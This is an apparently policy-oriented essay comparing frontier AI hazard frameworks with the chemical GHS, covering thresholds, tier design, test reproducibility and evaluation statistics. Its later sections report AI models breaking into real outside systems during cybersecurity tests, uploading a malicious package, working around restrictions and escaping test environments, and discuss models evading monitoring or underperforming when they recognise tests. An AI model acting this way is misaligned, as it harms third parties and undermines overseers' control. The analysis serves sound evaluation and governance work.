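### Which hazard classes to have

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety policy, has five tests for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track most closely:

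- There must be a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers must be able to measure the capability.
- The harm must be severe, which here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm must be "net new", so that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

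Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for further research. Persuasion is on neither list, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles it by other means, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

Most of these tests would suit an international scheme, but "net new" is an odd criterion for a hazard. A company has good reason to focus on what its product adds to the world, but a classification is supposed to describe the product itself. Arsenic, for example, is still toxic even though it has been available for centuries.

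Governments have chosen similar classes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow it must define measurable tiers by capability, but each developer decides where its tiers begin. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Like the Code, the law sets no tiers of its own, but large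 developers must publish their own thresholds and explain how they assess them.

Everyone on this list therefore agrees on biological and chemical weapons, and nearly everyone on cyberattacks. They also agree that losing control of a model is a danger, although they describe it in different ways. The agreement is weaker in three areas:

OpenAI has a class for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but its upper two tiers mention only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, and that the physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, are large. A "CBRN tier" can therefore suggest that a developer has tested for all four kinds of weapon when it has tested for two at most. It may have tested for only one, because OpenAI's policy uses biology tests as the indicator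 for chemistry as well. A model could do much better on questions about viruses than on questions about nerve agents, so separate classes would be safer.

**Manipulation.** The EU requires developers to consider manipulation, but OpenAI has set no tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for manipulation that it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected. It would be premature to ask countries to agree on this class.

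**Automated AI research** is a concern because a model that can do it could quickly produce successors that are more dangerous in every other class, not because it is a harm in itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for it, while OpenAI's governance framework mentions self-improvement only as part of loss of control. A hazard scheme could perhaps leave it out of the tiers and treat it as a reason to test models more often.

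### China's grading principles

Two documents from China use a different structure. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, sorts risks by where they come from. Some are inherent in the technology, such as unreliable safety mechanisms and models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers or refuse instructions. Others arise in its application, such as cyberattacks, or are side effects on society.

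The framework then grades risk by the system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches countermeasures to the grade. Only the level of intelligence describes the model, while the other two are forms of exposure, so the same model can get different grades in different services.

That makes the Chinese grades hard to line up with a capability tier. But a tier could help set a grade, because the grades depend partly on the level of intelligence, which has to be assessed somehow. A Chinese regulator could take an agreed tier for cyberattacks, for example, and add its own judgement about setting and scale to reach a national grade, much as regulators do with chemicals.

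The approach of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is closer to that of the Western companies. Its framework, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable outcomes, which create three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine release with monitoring, and those in the yellow zone need stronger protection and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release. The zones include a decision about how much risk to accept, which the GHS leaves out.

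### The thresholds side by side

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. The policies differ in how many levels they use and in what they compare a model with. Microsoft's, from February 2025, grades CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy as low, medium, high or critical.

| Scheme | Hazard classes | Levels | Absolute or relative |
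|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control; manipulation has no levels yet | 3 in each | Weapons: partly relative to the tools of 2021. Others: mostly absolute |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | 2 for weapons, 1 for each of the others | New weapons: relative to the best AI of 2023. Known weapons: no stated baseline |
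| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | 2, 1, 1 and 3 | Misuse: relative to a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | 4 in each | Weapons and cyberattack: relative, as "uplift" to an attacker |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
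| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack or serious crime without oversight, evading control | Left to the developer | Absolute definition of catastrophe |
| TC260, September 2026 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | 5 in China's scale | Absolute, by setting, intelligence and scale of use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Seven, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and self-replication | 3 zones in each | Limits of tolerable risk |

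The wording of the three best-known company policies leaves much to interpretation. The table gives the levels that correspond most closely. It omits OpenAI's Tier 1, which covers models below the company's lower threshold.

| Class | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough for a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
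| Biological and chemical weapons, upper | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human | Can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Helps the same groups enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattack, lower | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | None in the February 2026 version | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
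| Cyberattack, upper | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | None in the February 2026 version | None |
| Loss of control | Lower: matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. Upper: beats the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out evasion | People rely on it heavily, and it has enough access and capacity for subterfuge to make disastrous sabotage plausible | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control |

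The loss-of-control row combines thresholds that measure different things. Anthropic's depends partly on how much people rely on the model and what they let it access, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. That threshold is useful as a warning to the company, but it doesn't describe a property of the weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade abilities, such as evading monitoring, which suits a hazard scheme better. But OpenAI warns that its tiers in this row, apart from self-improvement, may change substantially, so any international version would have to be provisional.

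"Severe" also has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's governance framework follows California and counts harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own policy starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, yet the two documents use the same wording for the lower biological threshold. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of the world's basic systems, and deliberately avoids any statutory figure. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above California's threshold but would not fit Anthropic's description.

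### What to compare a model with

Many of the AI thresholds are based on how much a model adds to what people could already do. This is understandable, since a model that recites a chemistry textbook gives a poisoner little that a library would not. But whether a model meets such a threshold then depends on the choice of baseline, whereas a poison's LD50 does not depend on which other poisons are for sale.

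A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, keeps tiers fairly stable, so two models that can do the same things get the same tier even if they come out years apart. Testing against it gets harder over time, because volunteers who have used AI every day for years cannot return to what they knew in 2021. A moving baseline is easier to test against, but if testers compared each new model with the best one already on the market, a dangerous model would get a low tier as long as something equally dangerous was available. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier of hacking ability has the same weakness.

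Google DeepMind sets a model's level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it separately decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether other companies have released similarly capable models with weaker protections. An international scheme could likewise use a fixed baseline to set the tier and let national authorities consider what else is on the market afterwards.

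Even with a fixed baseline, words like "meaningful" and "significantly" do not specify whether to measure a model's effect as a ratio or a difference. Suppose one model raises the share of biology graduates who could complete a dangerous procedure from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, and a second model raises the share for an easier procedure from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100. The first model multiplies the success rate by 5 and the second by only 1.5. But expected harm depends on the difference between the rates with and without the model, as in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues. Over 1,000 attempts at each procedure, the first model adds 40 successes and the second adds 200. If the procedures are equally harmful, the second model does more damage, so the difference is the better measure for a scheme concerned with harm.

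### One biological model under three schemes

Differences in wording would not matter much if they led to the same result. A rough way to check is to apply the three company policies, read literally, to a few abilities a model could have.

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially helps biology graduates make a known toxin that could kill about 100 people | Lower threshold | Probably below both thresholds | Probably the lower level |
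| Substantially helps the same graduates make and release a known virus that could cause a global epidemic | Lower threshold | Lower threshold | Upper level |
| Helps the same graduates with the same virus, and can also make it unaided when connected to laboratory equipment | Upper threshold | Lower threshold | Upper level |

Each company would classify the toxin model differently. OpenAI's lower threshold covers any known biological or chemical threat and sets no minimum number of deaths, although a strict reader might infer one from the definition of severe harm. Anthropic requires serious potential for catastrophe, which 100 deaths would hardly meet. Google DeepMind's lower level, introduced in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe, seems to fit the case well.

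The epidemic virus, the case people worry about most, would cross a threshold at all three companies. It would reach only the lower of two thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the higher of two at Google DeepMind. The automated version would reach the higher threshold at OpenAI and stay at the same level at the other two. Anthropic's higher threshold is for new weapons, so making a known virus would not reach it, however little human help the model needed.

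The companies rank different things. OpenAI's upper tier depends on how new the threat is or how independently the model acts, Anthropic's on how new the weapon is, and Google DeepMind's on the scale of the harm. Each criterion is reasonable, but combining them in a single scale produces results that cannot be compared, and no simple table would convert one company's levels to another's.

The GHS faces a similar problem with acute toxicity. People can swallow a poison, absorb it through the skin or inhale it, and the doses are not comparable, so the GHS sets separate cut-offs for each route. A biological class could likewise have separate criteria for help to novices, help to experts and work without human involvement. Testers would need to specify the user's training, the time available and the list of tasks, and the results would determine the tier. For example, the lower tier might require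 that at least 10 more graduates in every 100 complete a fixed list of laboratory tasks with the model than with the tools of 2021.

The number 10 is as arbitrary as 300 mg/kg was. The more serious objection is that the test measures harm only indirectly. An LD50 measures death itself, at least in rats, but no responsible tester would let volunteers build a weapon, so they complete laboratory tasks instead. A model could score well on those tasks and still fail at a step the test left out. A number would therefore make tiers easier to compare, but not necessarily more accurate.

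Precise definitions also need repeated revision. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if, among other possibilities, AI doubles the rate of progress. In April 2026 it clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall abilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, as much as two normal years (9 × 9). In July the company revised the threshold again to account for the possibility that AI was speeding up research while other factors slowed it down. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

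A company can also choose a number that measures the wrong thing. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a standard that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is a clear standard for refusals, but it doesn't measure what a model could do for someone who got past them.

### How many tiers

More tiers give more warning but also more boundaries to argue about. OpenAI started with four levels, cut them to two in 2025 and has three in its 2026 governance framework. The upper two have changed little since 2025, so the main change has been in how the company describes less dangerous models.

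The argument for removing the lower levels was that they had no practical effect. By 2025 almost any decent model would be at least "Medium", and OpenAI was willing to release Medium models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objected that the lower levels had helped people think about how capable different models were and how fast they were approaching the dangerous levels. The GHS has a comparable tier, Category 5 for acute toxicity, which covers fairly weak poisons. The EU and the American workplace rules leave it out, and the other four categories work well without it.

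Three tiers would probably be enough for AI. The lowest would be a warning that a model is getting close to the next tier, and governments could attach few or no duties to it. Google DeepMind's new lower level for CBRN weapons has roughly this purpose, although the company applies some protections at that level.

### One tier for the whole model, or one for each class

A minister or a purchasing manager can understand a single rating such as "Tier 3" without knowing virology, and a law can refer to it in one line. A single rating would also often be a fair summary, because dangerous abilities tend to rise together as models become more capable. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for both biology and cybersecurity.

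Anthropic started with something like a single tier in 2023, when its AI Safety Levels applied to whole models as well as to the protections around them. In October 2024 it stopped using the term for models so that it could match protections to specific capabilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define each level before models reached the one below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is fairly strong evidence against a single tier, because Anthropic had tried one and had good reason to keep its own system simple.

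A model's single tier is usually its worst result in any class. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Medium" overall because it just reached "Medium" for persuasion, though it was "Low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Someone who saw only the overall rating might reasonably have worried about hacking. OpenAI later removed persuasion from its policy, and with it the only basis for the Medium rating. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests, most models were likewise in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none had reached it for cyberattacks.

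Taking the worst result also weakens the incentive to make a model safer. Suppose a model is in the top tier for cyberattacks and the middle one for biology. Its developer could spend months removing dangerous biological knowledge without changing the overall tier. An average would reward that work, but it has a worse flaw: a model that could help start an epidemic would be rated moderate as long as it was bad at hacking. Both methods also assume that the tiers in different classes are equally serious, a comparison GHS users are not supposed to make.

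The transport rules offer a way to keep some of the simplicity. Methanol travels as a flammable liquid with toxicity as a subsidiary hazard, and the drum carries a diamond-shaped label for each. But it has a single packing group, II. When a substance's hazards call for different packing groups, the strictest one normally applies. Packing groups can be compared across classes because they all indicate how strong the packaging has to be.

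An AI classification could likewise list a tier for each class and add one overall level for a specific purpose, such as deciding how well a developer must protect the weights from theft. The strictest requirement among the classes would set that level, because a thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities. A hospital or a bank choosing a model would still look at the separate tiers.

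## Choosing tests that give the same answer everywhere

A cut-off is useful only if laboratories that test the same thing usually end up on the same side of it. The chemical systems try to achieve this in two ways. For physical hazards such as explosion, they name the test and specify the equipment down to the thickness of the steel. For health hazards such as poisoning, they accept results from any scientifically sound method that meets international validation standards.

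### A fixed procedure for explosives

The tests for physical hazards are in the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019), which goes back to 1984 and serves both the transport rules and the GHS. One of its worked examples is musk xylene, a pale yellow powder that perfume makers have used as a cheap substitute for natural musk. Nobody makes it to explode, but its molecule resembles TNT's. The classifier works through a flow chart:

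1. Does it have explosive properties? In the gap test, testers fill a 40-centimetre steel tube with the powder and set off 160 grams of explosive at one end. The result is positive if the tube shatters completely or the blast punches a hole in a steel plate at the other end. Musk xylene shattered the whole tube. In the Koenen test, gas burners heat a smaller tube with a hole in its lid, and testers try narrower and narrower holes until the tube bursts into at least three pieces. The widest hole at which this happens is the result, and 1 mm or more is positive. Musk xylene scored 5 mm.
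2. Is it too insensitive to count as an explosive? Testers repeat the tests with less stringent criteria, for example by leaving a gap between the explosive charge and the sample. This time musk xylene did not detonate from the shock, but it still reacted violently when heated in the Koenen tube. It therefore stayed under consideration.
3. Is it too unstable to transport? Testers kept it at 75 °C for 48 hours, dropped a weight on it, rubbed it and set fire to it. It passed all four tests.
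4. What does it do in its packaging? Testers put a detonator in a 50-kilogram drum of the powder, and only the material around the detonator decomposed. They then lit a bonfire under three drums, which burned slowly with black smoke.

Musk xylene is therefore not classified as an explosive, and the classifier has to consider it for another class. Someone who had stopped after the first step would have classified it as an explosive. The procedure gives consistent results partly because it specifies the equipment, the order in which classifiers assess the test results, and what to do when tests disagree.

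Even so, the United Nations warns that the manual will not "unerringly lead to a proper classification" and assumes that testers are technically competent. Competent authorities can drop some tests, vary the details or ask for more. The aim is to have one test per property, but the manual still lists seven for sensitivity to impact, from at least six countries. One is recommended and the others are alternatives. Anyone who proposes a new test has to show that it is a significant improvement, and the test can only be an alternative until laboratories in other countries have tried it.

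Testers can also have trouble obtaining materials that meet the manual's exact specifications. A United Nations working paper (2012) discusses a Canadian survey of this problem and proposes new dimensions and tolerances for the gap test's steel tube. In practice, classifiers do not test every product. HSE's *UN test results*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the tests are most appropriate for explosives that are new, have unusual packaging or have no tested equivalent.

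### How often rat tests agree

The health criteria allow more choice of test. Laboratories have used several OECD test guidelines to measure LD50s in rats. *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014*, a study of data that companies submitted under EU law, found that most of the results came from one older guideline and that the spread of LD50 values differed between guidelines.

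One way to judge whether such tests are repeatable is to calculate how often repeated studies of a substance put it in the same category (US National Toxicology Program, 2025). *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) calculated this from 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals, the largest collection of its kind at the time. On average, a repeat study had about a 60% chance of putting a chemical in the same category.

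| Category in one study | Same category in repeats | Next category up or down | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most toxic) | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 5 (least toxic) | 75% | 24% | 1% |

For example, two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg, which are in Categories 1 and 4. Karmaus and colleagues could not explain the variation between studies by the chemicals' structure, properties or uses, and concluded that it probably came from the animals or the way laboratories ran the tests. The breed of rat can matter, since one breed can survive more than 400 times as much of a certain dioxin as another.

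The 60% figure is rough. The researchers often could not tell whether two identical results came from separate studies or from one study listed in two databases, so they kept only one of them, which removed some genuine agreement. But their formula also counts the study that first put a chemical in a category as agreeing with that category, so a chemical with two studies in two different categories counts as 50% agreement even though the studies disagree. The first problem lowers the figure and the second raises it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

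Karmaus and colleagues suggest treating any single LD50 as uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A chemical with a measured LD50 of 250 mg/kg could then have a true value anywhere from about 144 to 434 mg/kg, which could be above or below the cut-off at 300.

The GHS works despite this because most errors move a chemical by only one category, and because countries that accept each other's test data can classify a chemical from the same study without repeating it. Countries could also share results under an AI scheme, but an error of one tier would matter more because there would be only three tiers.

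### Four ways to test a model

The simplest AI evaluation is a set of questions with known answers, for example about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. It is inexpensive to run, and any laboratory can repeat it. But a model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to someone doing laboratory work.

Agent tasks test whether a model can do something. In a typical hacking exercise, the model gets a command line and has to find hidden text that it can reach only by exploiting a flaw. A computer can check the result, but each command affects what the model does next, so small differences early in a run can lead to a completely different ending. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that this strains a basic assumption of testing, that repeated trials sample the same stable process.

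In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. They can follow up a promising answer and find abilities that no fixed test covers. Red-teaming is good for showing that a dangerous ability exists, but if the specialists find nothing, the model may be safe or they may not have been skilled or patient enough. Two teams are also unlikely to try the same things.

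A controlled trial comes closest to measuring how much a model helps. Researchers randomly give some novices the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group finish a set of harmless laboratory tasks. The trouble is the number of people they need. Suppose 10% finish without the model and 20% with it, the 10-point difference used earlier as a possible lower tier. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly, its typical random error) is

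√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.07

That is 7 percentage points, so a trial's result could easily be anything from no benefit to a difference of 24 points. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the model helps at all. They would need even more to show that the difference was at least 10 points. Two laboratories would also have to recruit people with similar training, which may be hard across countries.

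### What the joint exercises found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a joint testing pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes in November 2024. According to South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, the pilot tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and showed that testing in several languages was possible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

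*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the next exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. The institutes tested two models in ten languages to see whether the language of a test changes the result. According to Korea AISI, they found that scoring was inherently subjective, translations were imperfect and automatic scoring had limits.

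A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking. The hacking part is the most useful for a classification scheme because the institutes changed one setting at a time. They tested two open models, "Model E" and "Model F", on two public sets of hacking tasks, Intercode (79 tasks) and the harder Cybench (40 tasks).

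| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Instructions | Two versions that asked for more structured reasoning | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Limit on tokens | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
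| Tools | Removed direct access to Python or the command line | Slightly lower scores; the models mostly found ways around it |
| Attempts at each task | From 5 to 10 | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

The choice of task set mattered most. With its usual instructions, Model E solved about two-thirds of Intercode but about a tenth of Cybench. A tier defined as "solves most professional hacking tasks" would therefore mean very little unless the definition named the tasks.

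The overall statistical analysis found no significant effect from the instructions, but small differences can change a model's tier. If the cut-off had been 65%, Model E would have scored above it with the usual instructions and below it with either of the other sets. Temperature clearly affected only one of the two models, probably because the other, Model F, had other settings that limited its randomness. (The report's summary of findings swaps the two models, but its detailed analysis supports the version in the table.) A single compulsory temperature could therefore put some models at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues suggest running a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test.

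Faults in the tests were another problem. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look less dangerous than it is. Two laboratories whose tests have different faults could also get different scores from identical weights.

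Scoring was unreliable in the part on fraud and leaks. Human scorers and two AI judges assessed whether agents had behaved safely. One judge's verdicts differed from the humans' in 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The AI verdicts were usually more lenient. The human scorers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor. A hacking task that requires finding a hidden text avoids most of these disagreements because the result is clear, which is often not true of help with biology.

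None of this shows how often two laboratories would give the same model the same tier. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three bodies that ran the hacking tests. The others were the British and Australian institutes. All three ran a common baseline to make their set-ups consistent, then divided the variations between them. Seah and colleagues do not compare the three sets of baseline scores. In the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests and other institutes mostly translated and scored them.

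*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had published only these three exercises by November 2026. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. AI therefore has no equivalent of the 60% figure for rats. The obvious next exercise would be for several laboratories to test the same models separately and compare results only at the end.

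### Problems that chemists do not have

A model's low score may mean only that the testers put too little effort into eliciting its capabilities, a problem that does not arise when a chemist tests whether acetone burns.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, of the parts of an agent's set-up it compared, the amount of information the agent received about the task had the largest effect on its score. More information could help more than a stronger model or a larger budget. This fits with the joint exercise, where changing the instructions had little effect, because the institutes changed how they asked the model to reason and not what it knew about the problem. A test protocol should probably specify exactly what the model is told about the task and be less strict about phrasing.

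Repeated runs of the same set-up also gave different results. In the same study, 42% of configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others, with a range of 18% to 72% depending on the task. In the joint exercise, Model F had mixed results on 57% of the Intercode tasks, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. Model E had mixed results on 49%.

A model's score can depend on how repeated attempts are counted. If a model solves a task once in ten attempts, the task adds a tenth of a point to its score when attempts are averaged, but a full point when one success is enough. Averaging is better for comparing models, but counting any success may better reflect the hazard when an attacker can try repeatedly and easily see which attempt worked.

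The Koenen test suggests a way to standardise elicitation. Its testers vary the hole size to make the conditions steadily harsher, and report the point at which the tube bursts. AI testers could similarly start with one attempt and simple tools, then add attempts, better agent software and finally a fixed amount of further training. They would report the least effort at which the model succeeded. A model that failed even at the last step could still be dangerous in the hands of someone who tried harder, but every laboratory would have stopped at the same point.

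Test questions also leak into training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can remember them without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Publishing a question set can therefore spoil it for every later model, whereas publishing the gap test doesn't change how musk xylene reacts to a shock. Intercode and Cybench are both public, so the models in the joint exercise may have already seen some of the tasks.

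Keeping the test questions secret reduces this risk but makes the result harder for outsiders to check. A practical compromise would be to publish the procedure and some sample questions, while a few official laboratories hold the real questions and replace them regularly. New questions would have to be as difficult as the old ones, or the tier boundary would move unintentionally.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The main worry in a test of ability is that a model might then do worse than it could, while in a test of behaviour it might be more or less careful than usual. Agents in the joint exercise sometimes carried out harmful tasks while describing them as simulations. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in the English tests and attributed many to unrealistic tools. More realistic tests should help, and testers can compare a model's results across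 tasks that look more or less artificial. But it is hard to prove that a model has shown everything it can do.

### When the test releases the hazard

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

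In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's models had already escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and CNN and The Indian Express have reported similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

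Here the models treated real systems as part of a test, which is the reverse of test recognition. This shows that a classification scheme could itself cause harm if it required many laboratories to run hacking tests without good containment. Explosives laboratories also release the hazard they are testing, but they do it in a protected area, and they begin with small samples when they suspect that a new product is explosive. AI testers could likewise start in a closed network and have someone else check that it is closed before the first run.

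However, without internet access, a model may fail a task mainly because it cannot download what it needs. This may have happened on some tasks in the joint exercise, where an automated scan found internet-access failures in nearly all of the roughly 40 Intercode tasks that the models usually failed. A saved copy of the relevant websites would be safer than a live connection, and it would make the test more repeatable because every laboratory would use the same pages.

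### The arithmetic of a cut-off

Even if two laboratories have identical equipment and make no mistakes, chance alone can make them disagree. Suppose a model can solve 60% of all the tasks of a certain kind, and the upper tier starts at 65%. The correct answer is that the model is below the cut-off. Each laboratory gives it *n* independent tasks, and the standard error of the score is

√(0.6 × 0.4/*n*)

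With 50 tasks, this is about 7 percentage points, more than the distance to the cut-off. The model reaches the upper tier if it solves 33 or more tasks, which happens about 24% of the time. The laboratories disagree when one puts it in the upper tier and the other does not, and the chance of that is

2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 0.36

They disagree about 36% of the time with 50 tasks, 15% with 200 and 2.5% with 500. Disagreement is most common for models near the cut-off. A model that could solve only 30% of the tasks would almost never reach the upper tier, even in the 50-task test.

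Evaluations are often small enough for this to matter. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, calculated typical standard errors of 1.6 points for a test with 500 questions, 3.3 points for one with 198 questions and 4 points for one with 100 decisions. Cybench has even fewer items, with only 40 tasks.

The calculation assumes that each laboratory draws its own tasks independently. If both use the same 50, they will agree more often. Suppose the model always solves 17 of them, never solves 7 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 26. Its average score is still 60%, but the laboratories disagree only about 27% of the time. However, they can both get the same wrong answer if the 50 tasks happen to suit the model.

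Similar tasks cause the opposite problem. If 500 tasks consist of 50 groups of ten close variants, a model that solves one variant will probably solve the others. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective number of tasks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the size of each group and *r* the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the 500 tasks are worth only about 91 independent ones. Two laboratories that each drew a new set of this kind would disagree more than a quarter of the time, not 2.5%. Writing more variants of an existing task is cheap, but it does much less good than the total suggests.

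### Making the results agree

Using more tasks is the most direct remedy, but a scheme does not need to run 500 tasks on every model. It could set a band around the cut-off and give a longer test only to models whose scores fall inside it. With 50 tasks and a cut-off of 65%, a band of two standard errors covers scores from 52% to 78%. A model that can solve 30% of the tasks would score in that band only about once in 1,000 tests, so most weak models would need only the short test, but the model that can solve 60% would usually need the longer one.

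Putting every model in the band straight into the upper tier would only move the cut-off from 65% to 52%, and laboratories would then disagree about models near 52%. A government may still want a lower cut-off because it thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It should give that reason openly and not present the lower cut-off as a way to deal with measurement error.

Some chemical rules would work badly with noisy scores. In the gap test, laboratories normally run two trials and use the more severe result. If an AI scheme used the highest score from any laboratory, more testing would make the answer worse, because the model that can solve 60% of the tasks would reach the upper tier 24% of the time with one laboratory, 42% with two and 93% with ten. A better rule would combine all the valid runs into one estimate. The scheme should still use the highest result when a laboratory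 has found a better way to bring out the model's ability, because that result is evidence about the model and not just luck.

Reference models would help laboratories find faulty set-ups. Every laboratory would first test the same few open-weight models, whose files do not change, and compare its scores with the agreed ones. If one laboratory got 50% where the others got 67%, it would look for missing files or broken tools before testing anything new. Chemists similarly check the Koenen burners by timing how fast they heat a tube of silicone oil. The United Nations also publishes example results for substances such as TNT and water, although it says that laboratories should not treat them as standard values.

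A reference model cannot correct every difference. A laboratory that used a high temperature setting might get the expected score for Model F and still underrate Model E. The scheme would need several reference models from different developers and would have to replace them as models improve, because testing a weak model reveals little about whether a set-up can bring out a strong model's abilities.

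Laboratories also need to keep enough information for others to find out why their results differ. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging everything an agent does, recording the version of the test environment and repeating tests with different random starting points and wordings, instead of choosing the best run. With repeated runs, a laboratory can calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks:

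variation between tasks / (variation between tasks + variation between runs)

An intraclass correlation near 1 means that repeated runs mostly agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used this measure and ran most of its systems up to 64 times on each question. It also counted any run that failed or took longer than two minutes as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for judging a product, but in a hazard test a slow connection could make a dangerous model look weak. A scheme could require a minimum intraclass correlation before approving a test, and it would need one rule for scoring failed runs.

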